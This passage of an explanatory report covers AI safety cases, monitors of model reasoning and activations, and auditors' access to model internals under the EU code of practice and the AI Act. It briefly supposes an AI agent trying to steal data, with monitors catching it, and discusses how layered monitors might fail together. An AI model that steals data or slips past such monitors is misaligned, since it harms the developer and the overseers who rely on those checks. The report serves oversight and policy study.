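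OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might argue that its monitors would catch an agent's attempt to steal data in time for staff to stop it. To support that claim, the developer would need to show which activity the monitors cover, how many known cases they catch, and how quickly staff can respond.

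OpenAI's November post says that multiple layers of protection reduce dependence on any single safeguard. A safety case that relies on this would also need evidence of how often the layers fail together. The post defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This definition doesn't mention activations, so a fall in monitorability doesn't show whether activation monitors have also become less accurate.

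### Access for outside auditors

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can't run a probe. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that external evaluators need to examine models' internals to find hidden risks. They also discuss how to protect the evaluators and the developer's data. Deeper access can make it easier to steal or tamper with a model, so the developer has a legitimate security reason to limit it as well as a commercial one.

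Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving their evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations". The same standard applies to independent external evaluators, who must have suitable expertise and security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code is voluntary and offers companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

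The words "as appropriate" leave room for disagreement, and the chapter tells companies to consider the security risks of deeper access. A company can also do without external evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none. The code therefore gives auditors a basis for requesting activations but no unconditional right to them.

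The AI Act is legally binding, and the Commission can request access to models from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This power doesn't give independent auditors access of their own. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. A company's account of its own compliance can't show whether an auditor would get the activations needed to test a probe.

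The code's terms also change once a model is on the market, when companies commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, a version with the fewest safety measures, and both versions' chains of thought where available. This list doesn't mention activations, so evaluators of a released model may have to rely on the written reasoning that OpenAI found less revealing in Astra.
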